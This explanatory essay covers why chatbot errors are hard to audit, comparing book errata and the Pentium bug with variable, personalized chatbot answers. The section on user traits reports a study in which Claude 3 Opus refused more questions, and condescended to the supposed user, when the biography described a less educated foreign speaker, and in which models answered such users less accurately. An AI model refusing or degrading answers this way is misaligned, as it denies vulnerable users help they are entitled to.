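# Why errors in chatbot answers are hard to audit and correct

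## How errors are corrected in reference works and software

An erratum is a published notice that identifies an error in a named passage of a fixed work and corrects it. Publishers of handbooks, textbooks and journals have long relied on errata, and software companies have similar routines that use bug reports and numbered releases. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer many of the questions that people used to look up in a handbook, and some of their answers are wrong. "Chatbot" here means the whole deployed product: the language model that produces the text, the hidden instructions that steer it, any memory of earlier conversations, web search, and the software that delivers it to users. Errors in a chatbot's answers are harder to correct than errors in a book, and the older practices help explain why.

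### One wrong dose in two places

The 21st edition of The Harriet Lane Handbook, a standard pediatric reference, misstated the dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller. It presented the dose for children and adolescents weighing 50 kilograms or more as weight-based, which it is not. The correct intravenous dose is 0.2 to 0.6 milligrams every two to four hours as needed. Anyone who read those figures as milligrams per kilogram would give a 50-kilogram teenager fifty times the intended amount.

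Elsevier's correction of a dosage error in the *Harriet Lane Handbook* was routine. Vanderbilt library's *Harriet Lane Handbook, 21e, has been restored to ClinicalKey* (2017) announced that the book was back on ClinicalKey, Elsevier's online service for clinicians, gave the correct wording, and offered owners of the printed book a sticker for page 915. Elsevier also alerted booksellers, and Barnes & Noble's *Correction* reported that a "potentially harmful dosage error" had been removed from the digital versions but was still in the printed book. Libraries can go further. Himmelfarb Library's *What happens when good info...isn't* describes what staff at a George Washington University library did when Elsevier withdrew the ninth edition of Rosen's Emergency Medicine from ClinicalKey over several dosage errors. They pointed their links to the eighth edition, added a note to the catalog, and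 took the printed copies off the open shelves.

If a doctor asks a chatbot the hydromorphone question, she may get the same mistake, a per-kilogram dose for a patient who should not be dosed by weight. The answer appears only in her account history, so if she misses the error, nobody else can catch it. If she knows the drug well, she may notice and object, and the next reply will probably give the right dose, but the correction won't reach anyone outside her conversation. A colleague at the next desk who asks the same question may get the correct dose and have no reason to suspect an error.

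That example is hypothetical, but a documented case involving a different substance shows how little evidence may remain. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per liter, against a normal upper limit of 7.3. The doctors who reported the case had no access to his conversation log and wrote that they would never know with certainty what he had read. The man said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot's answer was false, misleading, or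 a true statement about cleaning that he misapplied.

The doctors then put the question to ChatGPT 3.5. The reply again included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current products. It does illustrate a distinction that matters for correction, between error instances and error patterns. An error instance is one false or misleading statement in one answer given to one user. An error pattern is a chatbot's tendency to go wrong in a certain way across many answers. The doctors found evidence of a pattern, but they could not examine the answer that may have harmed their patient. In a printed book, the instance and the pattern coincide because the mistake on page 915 is in every uncorrected copy, and a reader who finds it in one copy can identify it in all the others.

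### Editions, errata lists and revision histories

To correct an error in print, someone has to be able to say exactly where it is. In July 1874 the Medical Examiner, a Chicago journal, reported that a patient of the physician E. F. Ingals had taken half a grain of strychnine three times a day, when the true dose was one twentieth of a grain. In a letter titled *Correction*, Ingals located the error at line 13 of page 353 in the July 15 issue and asked the journal to correct it in case a reader tried the larger dose. He wrote four days after the issue's date, and the journal printed his letter on August 1.

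Errata lists still identify mistakes by page. Plumb's *Tenth Edition Errata* lists those in the first printing of a veterinary drug handbook, including one on page 17, where one drug's entry contains another drug's name. Numbered editions also let a publisher trace an error back through earlier versions. Elsevier's notice *Important Correction* (2020) concerns a nursing textbook that recommended injecting epinephrine into a vein for a severe allergic reaction, in a concentration and amount that the corrected text allows only into muscle. The notice gives the faulty protocol's location on page 365 of the ninth edition and on the corresponding pages of the eighth, seventh and sixth, so anyone with one of those books can find the passage and change it. The list also shows that the dangerous instruction remained in the book through three revisions.

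Newspapers usually print a correction in a later issue and, online, amend the article and append a note. Wikipedia has no editions, but its software stores every saved change to an article as a separate revision, with the time and the account responsible. Any reader can compare two revisions, link to an old one or restore it. Someone who copied a wrong figure from an article on Tuesday gets no notice when another editor fixes it on Wednesday, but can still check what the article contained on Tuesday. A text that changes many times a day can therefore still be open to correction, provided that the old versions remain available.

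### Bug reports, trackers and the Pentium

Software can be identified in a similar way. A program that runs on a user's own machine has a version number, so two people can confirm that they are using the same version. A good bug report states the version, the steps that trigger the fault, the expected result and the actual one. Torun, Demircan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* how this worked in the 1970s and 1980s: a customer telephoned, a support worker typed the steps into a file, a developer tried to reproduce the fault, and the company sent out the fix on a new floppy disk. Reproducing the fault is the central step, because a developer who can trigger it at will can also check that it has been fixed.

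Dedicated trackers, which are databases of reported bugs and their status, followed in the 1980s and 1990s. At Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, engineers sorted bugs into five grades from critical to trivial and met to review them weekly, or up to twice a day near a release. Bugzilla, public since 1998, moved tracking to the web, and on newer platforms such as GitHub, developers can link a code change to the number of the bug it fixes. A changelog then lists for users what changed in each version. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program has also given publicly disclosed security flaws identifiers that all companies share, so that a vendor's fix and an administrator's checklist can refer to the same flaw. Heartbleed, for example, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, is CVE-2014-0160.

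The best-known bug report of the period concerned a computer chip. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several personal computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two). *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) recounts that he got a wrong total on June 13, 1994, checked his own code for mistakes, and found that his compiler was faulty. On October 4, after he had dealt with the compiler problem, the sums from his Intel Pentium still disagreed with those from an older 486 machine. He traced the difference to one pair of primes, and then to a single operation, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441.

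Nicely then ruled out the other possible causes. A second Pentium with a different manufacturer's motherboard made the same error, and so did an ordinary spreadsheet program. A 486 with the same type of internal data connection did not make the error, but a Pentium on display at an office supply store did. Nicely called Intel on October 24 and got no substantive answer. On October 30 he emailed about a dozen authors and magazines, asking them to test other machines.

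Strangers did much of the remaining work within days, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. Terje Mathisen in Oslo confirmed the example within hours of hearing about it. Andreas Kaiser in Germany posted two dozen numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong. Tim Coe, a chip engineer in California, used Kaiser's list to work out how the Pentium must be performing division, and predicted that 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 would show a much larger error. Coe did not own a Pentium, so he ran the calculation on a demonstration machine at a computer store. The correct quotient is about 1.33382, and the Pentium gave about 1.33374. Anyone with a spreadsheet could now test their own computer by doing the same division, multiplying the quotient by the divisor, and subtracting the result from the original number. The answer should be zero, but a flawed Pentium gave 256.

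The flaw was in a lookup table with 2,048 cells. To divide faster, the Pentium produced two binary digits of the quotient at each step, using a value from the table. Five cells that should have contained +2 contained 0, and a division that reached one of them gave a wrong result that later steps could not correct. Intel attributed the flaw to a script that dropped five entries, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the chip's circuitry under a microscope, traces it to a mathematical mistake that left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmless. Intel's own tests had already revealed the flaw by about the middle of 1994, and its engineers had quietly revised the chip.

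At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed a replacement. Intel (1994) announced on December 20 that any owner could have one, after heavy public criticism and after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Many accounts call this a recall, although owners had to request the replacement. Intel took a pretax charge of $475 million, according to its 1994 annual report.

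The repair was as easy to check as the bug. Nicely ran billions of divisions on replacement chips, using the bit patterns that had caused trouble, and found no errors. For people who kept the old chip, Coe, Mathisen, MathWorks and Intel engineers developed a software workaround. It checks each divisor for a risky pattern and, if it finds one, multiplies both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This moves the divisor out of the dangerous range without changing the quotient. Because all the risky divisors lay within five known intervals, the group could try to prove that the workaround covered every case, which testing could not have shown.

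### Five conditions of correction

The sticker for page 915 and the replacement Pentium have little in common as objects, but both depended on the same five conditions.

1. The object is fixed. A Pentium that got a division wrong on October 4 still got it wrong on October 22, which is what allowed Nicely to rule out other causes one at a time. An old revision that anyone can retrieve, as on Wikipedia, serves the same purpose.
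2. The object is the same for all users. Coe could confirm on a store's computer in California a prediction that he had drawn from a list posted in Germany.
3. People can notice the error and show it to others. Ingals needed only a page and line number, and Coe's division fits on a postcard.
4. Someone can repair the error and confirm that the repair has worked.
5. Those affected can learn of the error and the correction. Elsevier did not know who owned the handbook and did not need to. Every owner of an uncorrected copy had the same problem, so one announcement through libraries and booksellers could serve them all.

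The fifth condition depends heavily on the second. If only some copies had contained the wrong dose, and no one knew which, a general announcement would have alarmed every owner without helping any of them find out whether their copy had the error.

### Where the older practices fall short

Meeting these conditions makes correction possible but does not guarantee it. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scholarly publishing, quotes a survey of oncologists in which 59 percent had noticed errors in cancer publications, but only 13 percent had reported one. In the same survey, 33 percent did not read errata. According to *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, database records for errata to clinical trials frequently give no indication of what the error was. *Correction notices in psychology* mentions several notices that still contained errors or introduced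 new ones.

Newspapers also have a poor record of correcting errors. One researcher, writing for Nieman Lab, followed up factual errors reported to ten American dailies and found that 97 percent went uncorrected. Newspapers have an incentive to avoid corrections. A later study, summarized in Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023), found that corrections leave readers better informed but less trusting of the outlet that published them.

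Even the Pentium flaw was hard for users to notice. Nicely estimated that about a million people had used the chip for more than a year without noticing it, and Intel estimated that it affected one in nine billion random divisions. Its discovery depended on someone who happened to be running an unusual calculation in duplicate. Other faults don't recur reliably. Nicely writes that he has encountered more than fifty other machine errors since 1994, from causes such as defective memory chips and disk failures, and that in several cases his only clue was a different result from a second machine. Torun and colleagues note that many bug reports on GitHub also lack details needed to reproduce a fault, such as the steps or the user's setup.

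Cloud software weakened the first two conditions well before chatbots arrived. A company can change a program on its servers overnight, for all users or only for a trial group. Users have no old copy to compare with the new one, and often no version number to quote in a complaint. Chatbots are mostly cloud software, so they have this problem too, and the way they produce answers adds several more.

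### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that developers fit to enormous amounts of text and then train further to give useful replies. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate a long stretch of working in the same way, and the user may see little or none of it.

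Suppose that a model answering a question about hydromorphone has written "0.2 to 0.6 mg", and that it has a 97 percent chance of continuing with "per dose" and a 3 percent chance of continuing with "per kilogram", which would be an overdose. If a thousand doctors ask the identical question and all their answers reach this point, about thirty of the answers will give the overdose. Each of those thirty answers contains an error instance, and the 3 percent tendency is the error pattern. A tester who generated the answer once (one run) would most likely see the correct dose and move on.

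In practice, the thousand doctors would not supply identical text, because the model receives more than the question. Hidden instructions, written by the provider or by a business that has built a product on the model, come first and may set the tone, the permitted subjects or the date. The model also receives earlier messages from the current conversation and, if the product has a memory, may receive notes from the user's past conversations. All of this affects the probabilities, and researchers have measured how much answers vary as a result.

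When a chatbot uses web search, the software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This can make answers more accurate, but it can also introduce mistakes from the pages. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The same question can also get a different answer a week later because the pages have changed.

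A chatbot's provider can replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions or adjust the search system at any time. According to eCampusOntario's *Limitations of LLMs*, a guide for educators that draws on work from 2024, users got only broad announcements of major updates, without the itemized changelogs that accompany other software. Providers have since published detailed accounts of some failures, but users still have few ways to tell which change, if any, altered a given answer.

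A wrong dose from a chatbot also has no author, in the ordinary sense, who wrote "per kilogram" by mistake, and there is usually no table with five empty cells for an engineer to find. Shao argues that because training is opaque, it is difficult to explain or audit why a model produced a specific output.

### The argument against errata for chatbots

These features support the argument that errata cannot do for chatbots what they do for books. The argument is most persuasive for error instances. It is weaker for error patterns, because many users may encounter the same pattern and a provider may be able to reduce it for all of them at once. Errors that don't look wrong are also not unique to chatbots, since the epinephrine protocol didn't look wrong either and lasted for four editions. But every reader of that textbook had the same page, so one reader who knew better could have reported the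 error for everyone.

1. A chatbot's answers are not fixed. The same question can produce a different answer on the next run, and the provider can change the product in between.
2. They are not shared. Each user receives a separate answer, which may depend on that user's conversation, memory and search results.
3. They are not public. The exchange takes place in a private account, where outsiders cannot examine it.
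4. They are not visibly wrong. A false answer has the same fluent form as a true one, and often only one person reads it.
5. Correction by erratum needs a fixed and shared object whose errors people can notice and show to others, so that someone can repair them, confirm the repair and notify those affected.
6. Therefore errata cannot work for chatbots as they do for books.

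## Why the same question gets different errors

A user-specific error appears for one user or conversation but not for others asking the same thing. In the hydromorphone example, one doctor gets a per-kilogram dose while a colleague gets the correct one. The error may be due to chance, since every answer involves a random draw. Or the chatbot's input may have contained something extra, such as a note from an earlier conversation with the first doctor, that made the wrong dose more likely. Her screen looks the same either way. If the error was due to chance, anyone could get it by asking often enough, but if a stored note was responsible, perhaps only she could.

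### Luck and context

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) offer a notation that helps separate the effects of chance and context. Let x be a question, u the information that a chatbot has about the user, and y a possible answer. The model gives answer y with probability p(y | x) without u in its input, and p(y | x, u) with it. Sun and colleagues attribute an error to personalization when the model's most probable answer is wrong with u but right without it. They write this test as Hall(x, u), short for hallucination, which equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

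Suppose the 3 percent chance of a per-kilogram dose in the earlier example applies when the model has no user information. The doctor has spent a week asking about children's antibiotics, which doctors often dose by weight, and notes from those conversations raise the probability of the per-kilogram answer to 60 percent. It is now the most probable answer, so Hall(x, u) is 1. If the notes had raised it only to 40 percent, Hall(x, u) would be 0, although the model would be about thirteen times more likely to give her an overdose as its answer than without the notes. The test also gives 0 when the model is usually wrong even without the notes. It therefore detects clear cases of harm from personalization but misses weaker ones. A finer measure would compare the total probability of wrong answers with and without u.

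A doctor with no stored notes still faces the 3 percent risk. If the chatbot's answer to her contains the overdose and its answer to her colleague doesn't, the error is user-specific, but u didn't cause it. To find out whether u mattered, someone would have to run the question many times with her information and many times without it. She is unlikely to do that during a shift, and an outsider doesn't have her information.

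### Fifty runs of the same question

Answers vary a lot even when u is almost empty. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in, with the location set to Germany or the United States. They ran each of the 1,200 combinations of question, chatbot and country fifty times between July 11 and 14, 2026, which produced 60,000 responses. The questions all called for a list and covered facts, health, science, local matters and products.

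Two runs of the same combination named different first items 32 percent of the time. The first item changed at least once in about three-quarters of the combinations, and only 65 combinations returned the same list in every run. Updates during the collection do not explain the variation. Most sets of fifty runs took a few minutes, and runs close together in time were no more alike than runs further apart.

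The 32 percent measures disagreement, not errors. Fifty answers that all put the same wrong item first would count as perfect agreement, and answers that rotate among several good board games would count as disagreement. Answers to objective questions were clearly more consistent than answers to subjective ones. The figure also doesn't cover people who use an account. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured answers given to logged-out visitors, for whom the chatbot has no memory or earlier conversations to draw on, so the variation they found does not come from personalization. They did not test how much personalization adds.

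The chatbots sometimes disagreed completely. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every run. Perplexity never listed it and gave the same three other sports every time. A user who checked the answer by asking the same chatbot again would not have discovered the disagreement. Changing the country made little difference on average, but for about one question in six it noticeably changed the answers on at least one chatbot.

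Differences between individual questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how consistent the answers were, while topic, chatbot and country together accounted for less than 5 percent. These data therefore don't show that health questions, for example, are safe from variation. Answers were also more consistent for questions the researchers wrote themselves than for those they took from existing collections, so a test of hand-written questions may make a chatbot look more consistent than it is for the public.

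Busch-Geertsema and colleagues observed each product from outside, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from search, the model, or experiments by the provider. Other researchers have isolated some of these causes by changing one thing at a time.

### Sampling and servers

Random sampling produces variation only when the model gives substantial probability to more than one answer. A setting called temperature controls how much weight unlikely tokens get. A low temperature favors the most probable token, and at zero the software always picks it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows that models can differ widely in consistency at the same low temperature of 0.2. Models predicted survey respondents' answers from descriptions of them, ten times for each description. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement,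 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on two survey questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other. Sampling alone therefore doesn't make every chatbot inconsistent, but a user has no way to know how consistent a given product is on a given question.

Even at temperature zero, a chatbot can answer the same question differently. Computers round numbers, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. On a busy server, that order can depend on which other users' requests are in the same batch. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

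In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sent identical text to four models with random sampling switched off and compared the answers from repeated runs. One answer was right and the other wrong in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models were small or are now old. Public chatbots do not usually let users switch sampling off, so the result matters mainly to testers, who often set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible but may still be unable to reproduce a particular error.

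### Wording

Few people type a question in the same words. Faghih and colleagues tested whether rewording a question has a larger effect than running the same text again. They took about 400 questions, wrote seven versions of each, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and ran every version five times with ordinary sampling. Language models checked that the rewritten questions kept their meaning. Human annotators then checked pairs of questions and agreed with the models on 97 to 98 percent of them.

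In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording a question changed whether the model answered correctly more often than repeating the same wording did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the open model Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time between repeated runs and 17.2 percent of the time between different wordings. In the one exception, the model got nearly every question wrong, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

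Across a larger group of about twenty models, whether an answer was correct depended on the question's wording for a median of 55 percent of TruthfulQA questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the median was 37 percent. Asking whether a model knows the answer to one of these questions makes little sense, since it gives some people the right answer and others a wrong one.

This makes a complaint harder to check. If the doctor reports an error and a tester retypes her question in tidier language, the tester has changed something that may have caused the error. Repeating one wording many times can also miss errors that other wordings would produce. When Faghih and colleagues asked each question in five wordings instead of asking one wording five times, the share of questions answered correctly all five times fell by between 0.5 and 11.3 percentage points.

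### Conversation history and memory

Earlier messages and stored notes can help a model, for instance when a user has already mentioned an allergy, but they can also skew a factual answer toward something the user once talked about. Sun and colleagues built a test, PFQABench, to measure this effect. It contains 500 questions that a model can answer only from a user's past conversations and 500 factual questions whose answers should not depend on the user.

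Sun and colleagues wanted factual questions that were close in topic to a user's chat history but that the history could not answer. For each of 500 users with long histories, a search program looked for factual questions that resembled the user's conversations, ranked them by how often and how closely they matched, and kept the top hundred. The researchers then drew one question from that hundred. PFQABench therefore tests hard cases, and its error rates do not apply to the ordinary mix of questions that people ask.

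On those cases, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.8 percent of the factual questions correctly with retrieved history in its input. When Sun and colleagues added a detector that removed the influence of the history wherever it seemed harmful, accuracy rose to 80.8 percent. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", and that history did not contain the answer. A model that followed this instruction would do badly for a reason that has little to do with commercial memory features. The instructions less easily explain why factual accuracy fell further in all three models as the researchers put more of the history into the prompt.

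They also simulated the effect on learning, using very small models as students instead of people. The students asked larger models, acting as teachers, about 100 questions that the students could not answer alone. (The teachers had 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Leading commercial models probably have far more.) Students with a personalized teacher were on average 10.5 percent less accurate across eight pairs of teacher and student. But the ordinary teachers had to explain the subject in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized ones had to answer concisely from the chat history. A student would probably learn less from a short answer whether or not it was personalized, so the 10.5 percent does not isolate the effect of personalization.

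The experiments show that irrelevant history can turn a right answer into a wrong one in small open models. They do not establish how often this happens in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers choose what to store and how to present it to the model.

Stored notes can also go out of date. A note that a user is pregnant or takes a certain drug may be correct when it is saved but dangerous months later. *STALE* (2026) tests whether AI agents recognize that a memory no longer holds. In five repeated runs on a subset of 20 cases, every model stayed well below 60 percent overall. Other people may be unable to reproduce an error caused by an outdated note, because only one account contains that note.

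### User traits and language

Users also reveal things about themselves, deliberately or through the way they write. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether this changes the quality of answers in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and a set of science exam questions. They kept the questions the same and varied the person's education, command of English and country of origin.

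On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the question came with a biography describing the user as having little education or being a non-native speaker of English. The differences on the science questions were smaller, and for GPT-4 they could have been due to chance. Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of the time when the biography combined little education with a foreign background, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. In some refusals, Claude told the supposed user that the subject seemed to lie outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

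Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures describe the products of 2024. The biographies were also artificial, and a language model wrote most of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies tend to be caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. All the questions were in English, so the experiment does not show what happens in other languages.

The design is still useful because it shows how the people most likely to look for an error can fail to see it. A well-educated tester who writes fluent English and gets a correct answer learns little about what a less educated user would get. The people harmed may also be less able to recognize a wrong answer. If a provider's memory feature stores such traits, they become part of u in every later conversation, even if the user never mentions them again.

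### Search results

When a chatbot searches the web, the model usually decides what to search for, and that decision can vary like any other output. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), Gupta, Bhatia and Li studied a working system that answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each with the same model, settings and documents, and they knew which page contained the answer to each question.

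In a given run, the system found that page for 61.5 percent of the questions. It found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4 percent of the questions, and in all ten for only 50.9 percent. So for nearly one question in five, whether the system found the right page depended on the run. Missing the page does not always lead to a wrong answer, since another page may contain the same information, but two users who ask the same question may get answers based on different pages.

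Gupta and colleagues then compared the answers in pairs. A language model classified about 8,100 of some 33,000 pairs as different in meaning, and for each of these the researchers looked for the first step where the two runs differed. In 44 percent, that step was the search. The most common single cause was that the system had sent out a different number of searches at the start. In another 18 percent, the two runs had followed the same steps and only the final text differed. The answers in 185 of these pairs contradicted each other on a matter of fact.

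Documents on the open web also change. A system could not have repeated Google's error if it had searched before the April Fool's story about microscopic bees appeared, or if it had found a different page. To reconstruct such an error, an investigator would need the user's question, the searches, and the pages as they were at the time.

### Routing and silent updates

The name of a chatbot does not identify the model behind it. Providers may use software to route some requests to a faster model and others to a stronger one, and they may test a new version on some users first. The records of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues show how little of this is visible from outside. ChatGPT's responses were labelled with one model in 19,996 cases and a variant in four. Gemini's were labelled "Flash" in most cases, "3.5 Flash" in 93 and had no label in 46. Perplexity's had no label. In 101 of the 1,200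 combinations, the label changed within the fifty runs, with no consistent effect on the answers. Even when the label stayed the same, the model, the hidden instructions or the search system may have changed.

An update changes how likely each error is for all users. An error that appeared in 3 percent of runs on Monday may appear in 30 percent on Friday, or may disappear before anyone notices it. Some server faults have a similar effect, but only for some users. A tester who can't reproduce last week's error therefore has to consider that the chatbot may have changed since then.

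### How many runs it takes to see an error

Even if nothing changes and the tester has the exact input, the error may not appear. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly in 10 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, a tester who asks five times has about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of getting five correct answers.

If the error rate is e, the probability that the error appears in none of n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, a tester needs enough runs to bring that probability down to 5 percent. For an error rate of 10 percent, this takes 29 runs. For low error rates, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

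| Share of runs with the error | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 29 |
| 3 percent | 86 percent | 99 |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 299 |

These numbers apply to one question, and the number of answers needed to audit a whole chatbot has to be calculated separately. They also assume that the tester recognizes the error on sight and faces the same probabilities as the user. For the doctor whose stored notes raise the chance of the overdose from 3 to 60 percent, a tester with her notes would need four runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error, while a tester without them would need 99. If the error occurs only with the notes, a tester without them will never see it, however many runs they do.

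Learning which answer a chatbot usually gives takes even more runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues examined questions where two items came first almost equally often. Samples of eight runs identified the more frequent item only about half the time, and samples of 25 runs did so about 60 percent of the time.

### Steady scores can hide changing answers

The evidence so far favors the view that a chatbot's errors happen by chance in individual conversations. But the same model often gets almost the same total score each time it takes a test, which seems to imply that it makes the same mistakes each time.

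Two models with the same average score can differ in how consistently they fail the same questions. For example, two models might each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on average, but the first always fails the same ten, while the second has a 10 percent chance of failing any question each time it is asked. The second model's total usually lands within a few points of 90, so a single score would not distinguish the two. If five people ask each model the same question, though, the first gives all five a correct answer on 90 percent of questions, and the second does so on only 59 percent (0.9⁵). A complete errata list would need only ten entries for the first model but would have to include every question for the second.

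Real models fall between these extremes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions and graded each answer as right, wrong or, on factual questions, not attempted. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but for up to 23 percent of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings. In one case, 23 percent of the grades changed but accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses canceled out. Larger models were generally more consistent than small ones. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, are now old.

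A chatbot's answers can change even when the wording of the question stays the same. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests AI agents that work with a chemistry simulator on 200 multiple-choice questions. In four runs, GPT-5.1 got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, and its answers to the other 118 (59 percent) switched between right and wrong. Its total score had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 4.1 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 points for the percentage of heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin.

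By contrast, scores varied little on an exam with a published rulebook. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 questions about Scrum, a widely used method for organizing software teams. Each model took the test five times under each of three sets of instructions, and its best and worst totals never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. DeepSeek Chat answered about 90 percent correctly. If its errors had fallen on questions at random, its total would have had a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, but the observed values were 0.17 to 0.34. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but such a small spread suggests that most of its errors fell on the same questions each time.

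### Errors that chatbots share

Some of those Scrum errors also appeared in models from different companies. One question asked whether the Product Owner, who decides what a team should build, is the main person responsible for engaging with stakeholders. The answer key marks this false because the official Scrum Guide gives that task to the whole team, but all three models answered true. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from blogs and older courses, which usually describe the Product Owner as the main contact. Telling the models to rely on the Scrum Guide did not correct the error.

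The examples are not all equally convincing, since they were chosen from questions that every model had failed, and on one question the models' answer was defensible under another passage of the Guide. Still, the Product Owner error is very close to a misprint, because people using different products can get the same wrong statement, for a reason that can be described.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models. On one collection of four-option questions, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer substantially more often than the one-third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design, and between more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore increasingly share the errors that remain.

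Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Yet there were only five questions that every model got wrong, and several of those were flawed, such as by referring to a document that the prompt did not include. On 67 percent of the questions, some models were right and others wrong. A user who consulted a different chatbot would often have avoided the error, but could not have known which of the two to believe. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

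Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate agreement between models because each question has only a few wrong answers. Models may also share a habit unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) analyzed 24 models and rotated the order of the options. Apart from overall skill, the strongest common pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended mostly on one small model, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was excluded.

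Questions without fixed options avoid this problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model that accounted for how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2 percent. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7 percent. These figures count shared failures, in which the models may have given different wrong answers. Seventeen is also a small number of cases, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. But if models failed independently, all 67 would almost never miss the same problem.

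Each chatbot user gets a separately generated answer, but thousands of users may still receive the same false statement.

### Why patterns can be cataloged

An error is most clearly individual when it comes from an unlikely draw, a near-tie between tokens, or a search that missed the right page. Ali found no detectable link between a single model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. A user who catches one such error learns very little about where the next one will be. Errors are most clearly shared when they come from a misconception that is common in training text, or from a type of wording that misleads many models in the same way.

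Errors that depend on personal context can recur among people whose context is similar. If notes about weight-based antibiotics make an overdose more likely, they may do so for every doctor with similar notes. This pattern would be important, but the people affected would not know they have anything in common. A tester could find it only by guessing which kind of history to supply, as Sun and colleagues did when they looked for conversations that resembled the questions.

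A pattern can go into a catalog because other people can check how often it occurs. An entry for the Scrum error could give the question, the wrong answer, the correct answer with its source, the models and the date. Anyone with access to those models could then ask the question again and count the wrong answers. An entry for the hydromorphone error would also need a rate, for example that 3 of 100 runs gave a per-kilogram dose when the chatbot had no stored notes. Someone would have to repeat that count after each update.

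An auditor can find out what a chatbot said in a particular conversation only from a record of it. Asking the same question another hundred times may produce three more answers that recommend an overdose, but it cannot show what the chatbot told a particular doctor last Tuesday.

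## Private conversations and the missing public record

A record of the doctor's conversation usually exists in her account and, at least for a while, on the provider's servers. But neither she nor the provider publishes it, and errors in an unpublished answer can go uncorrected for several reasons.

### What "unpublished" can mean

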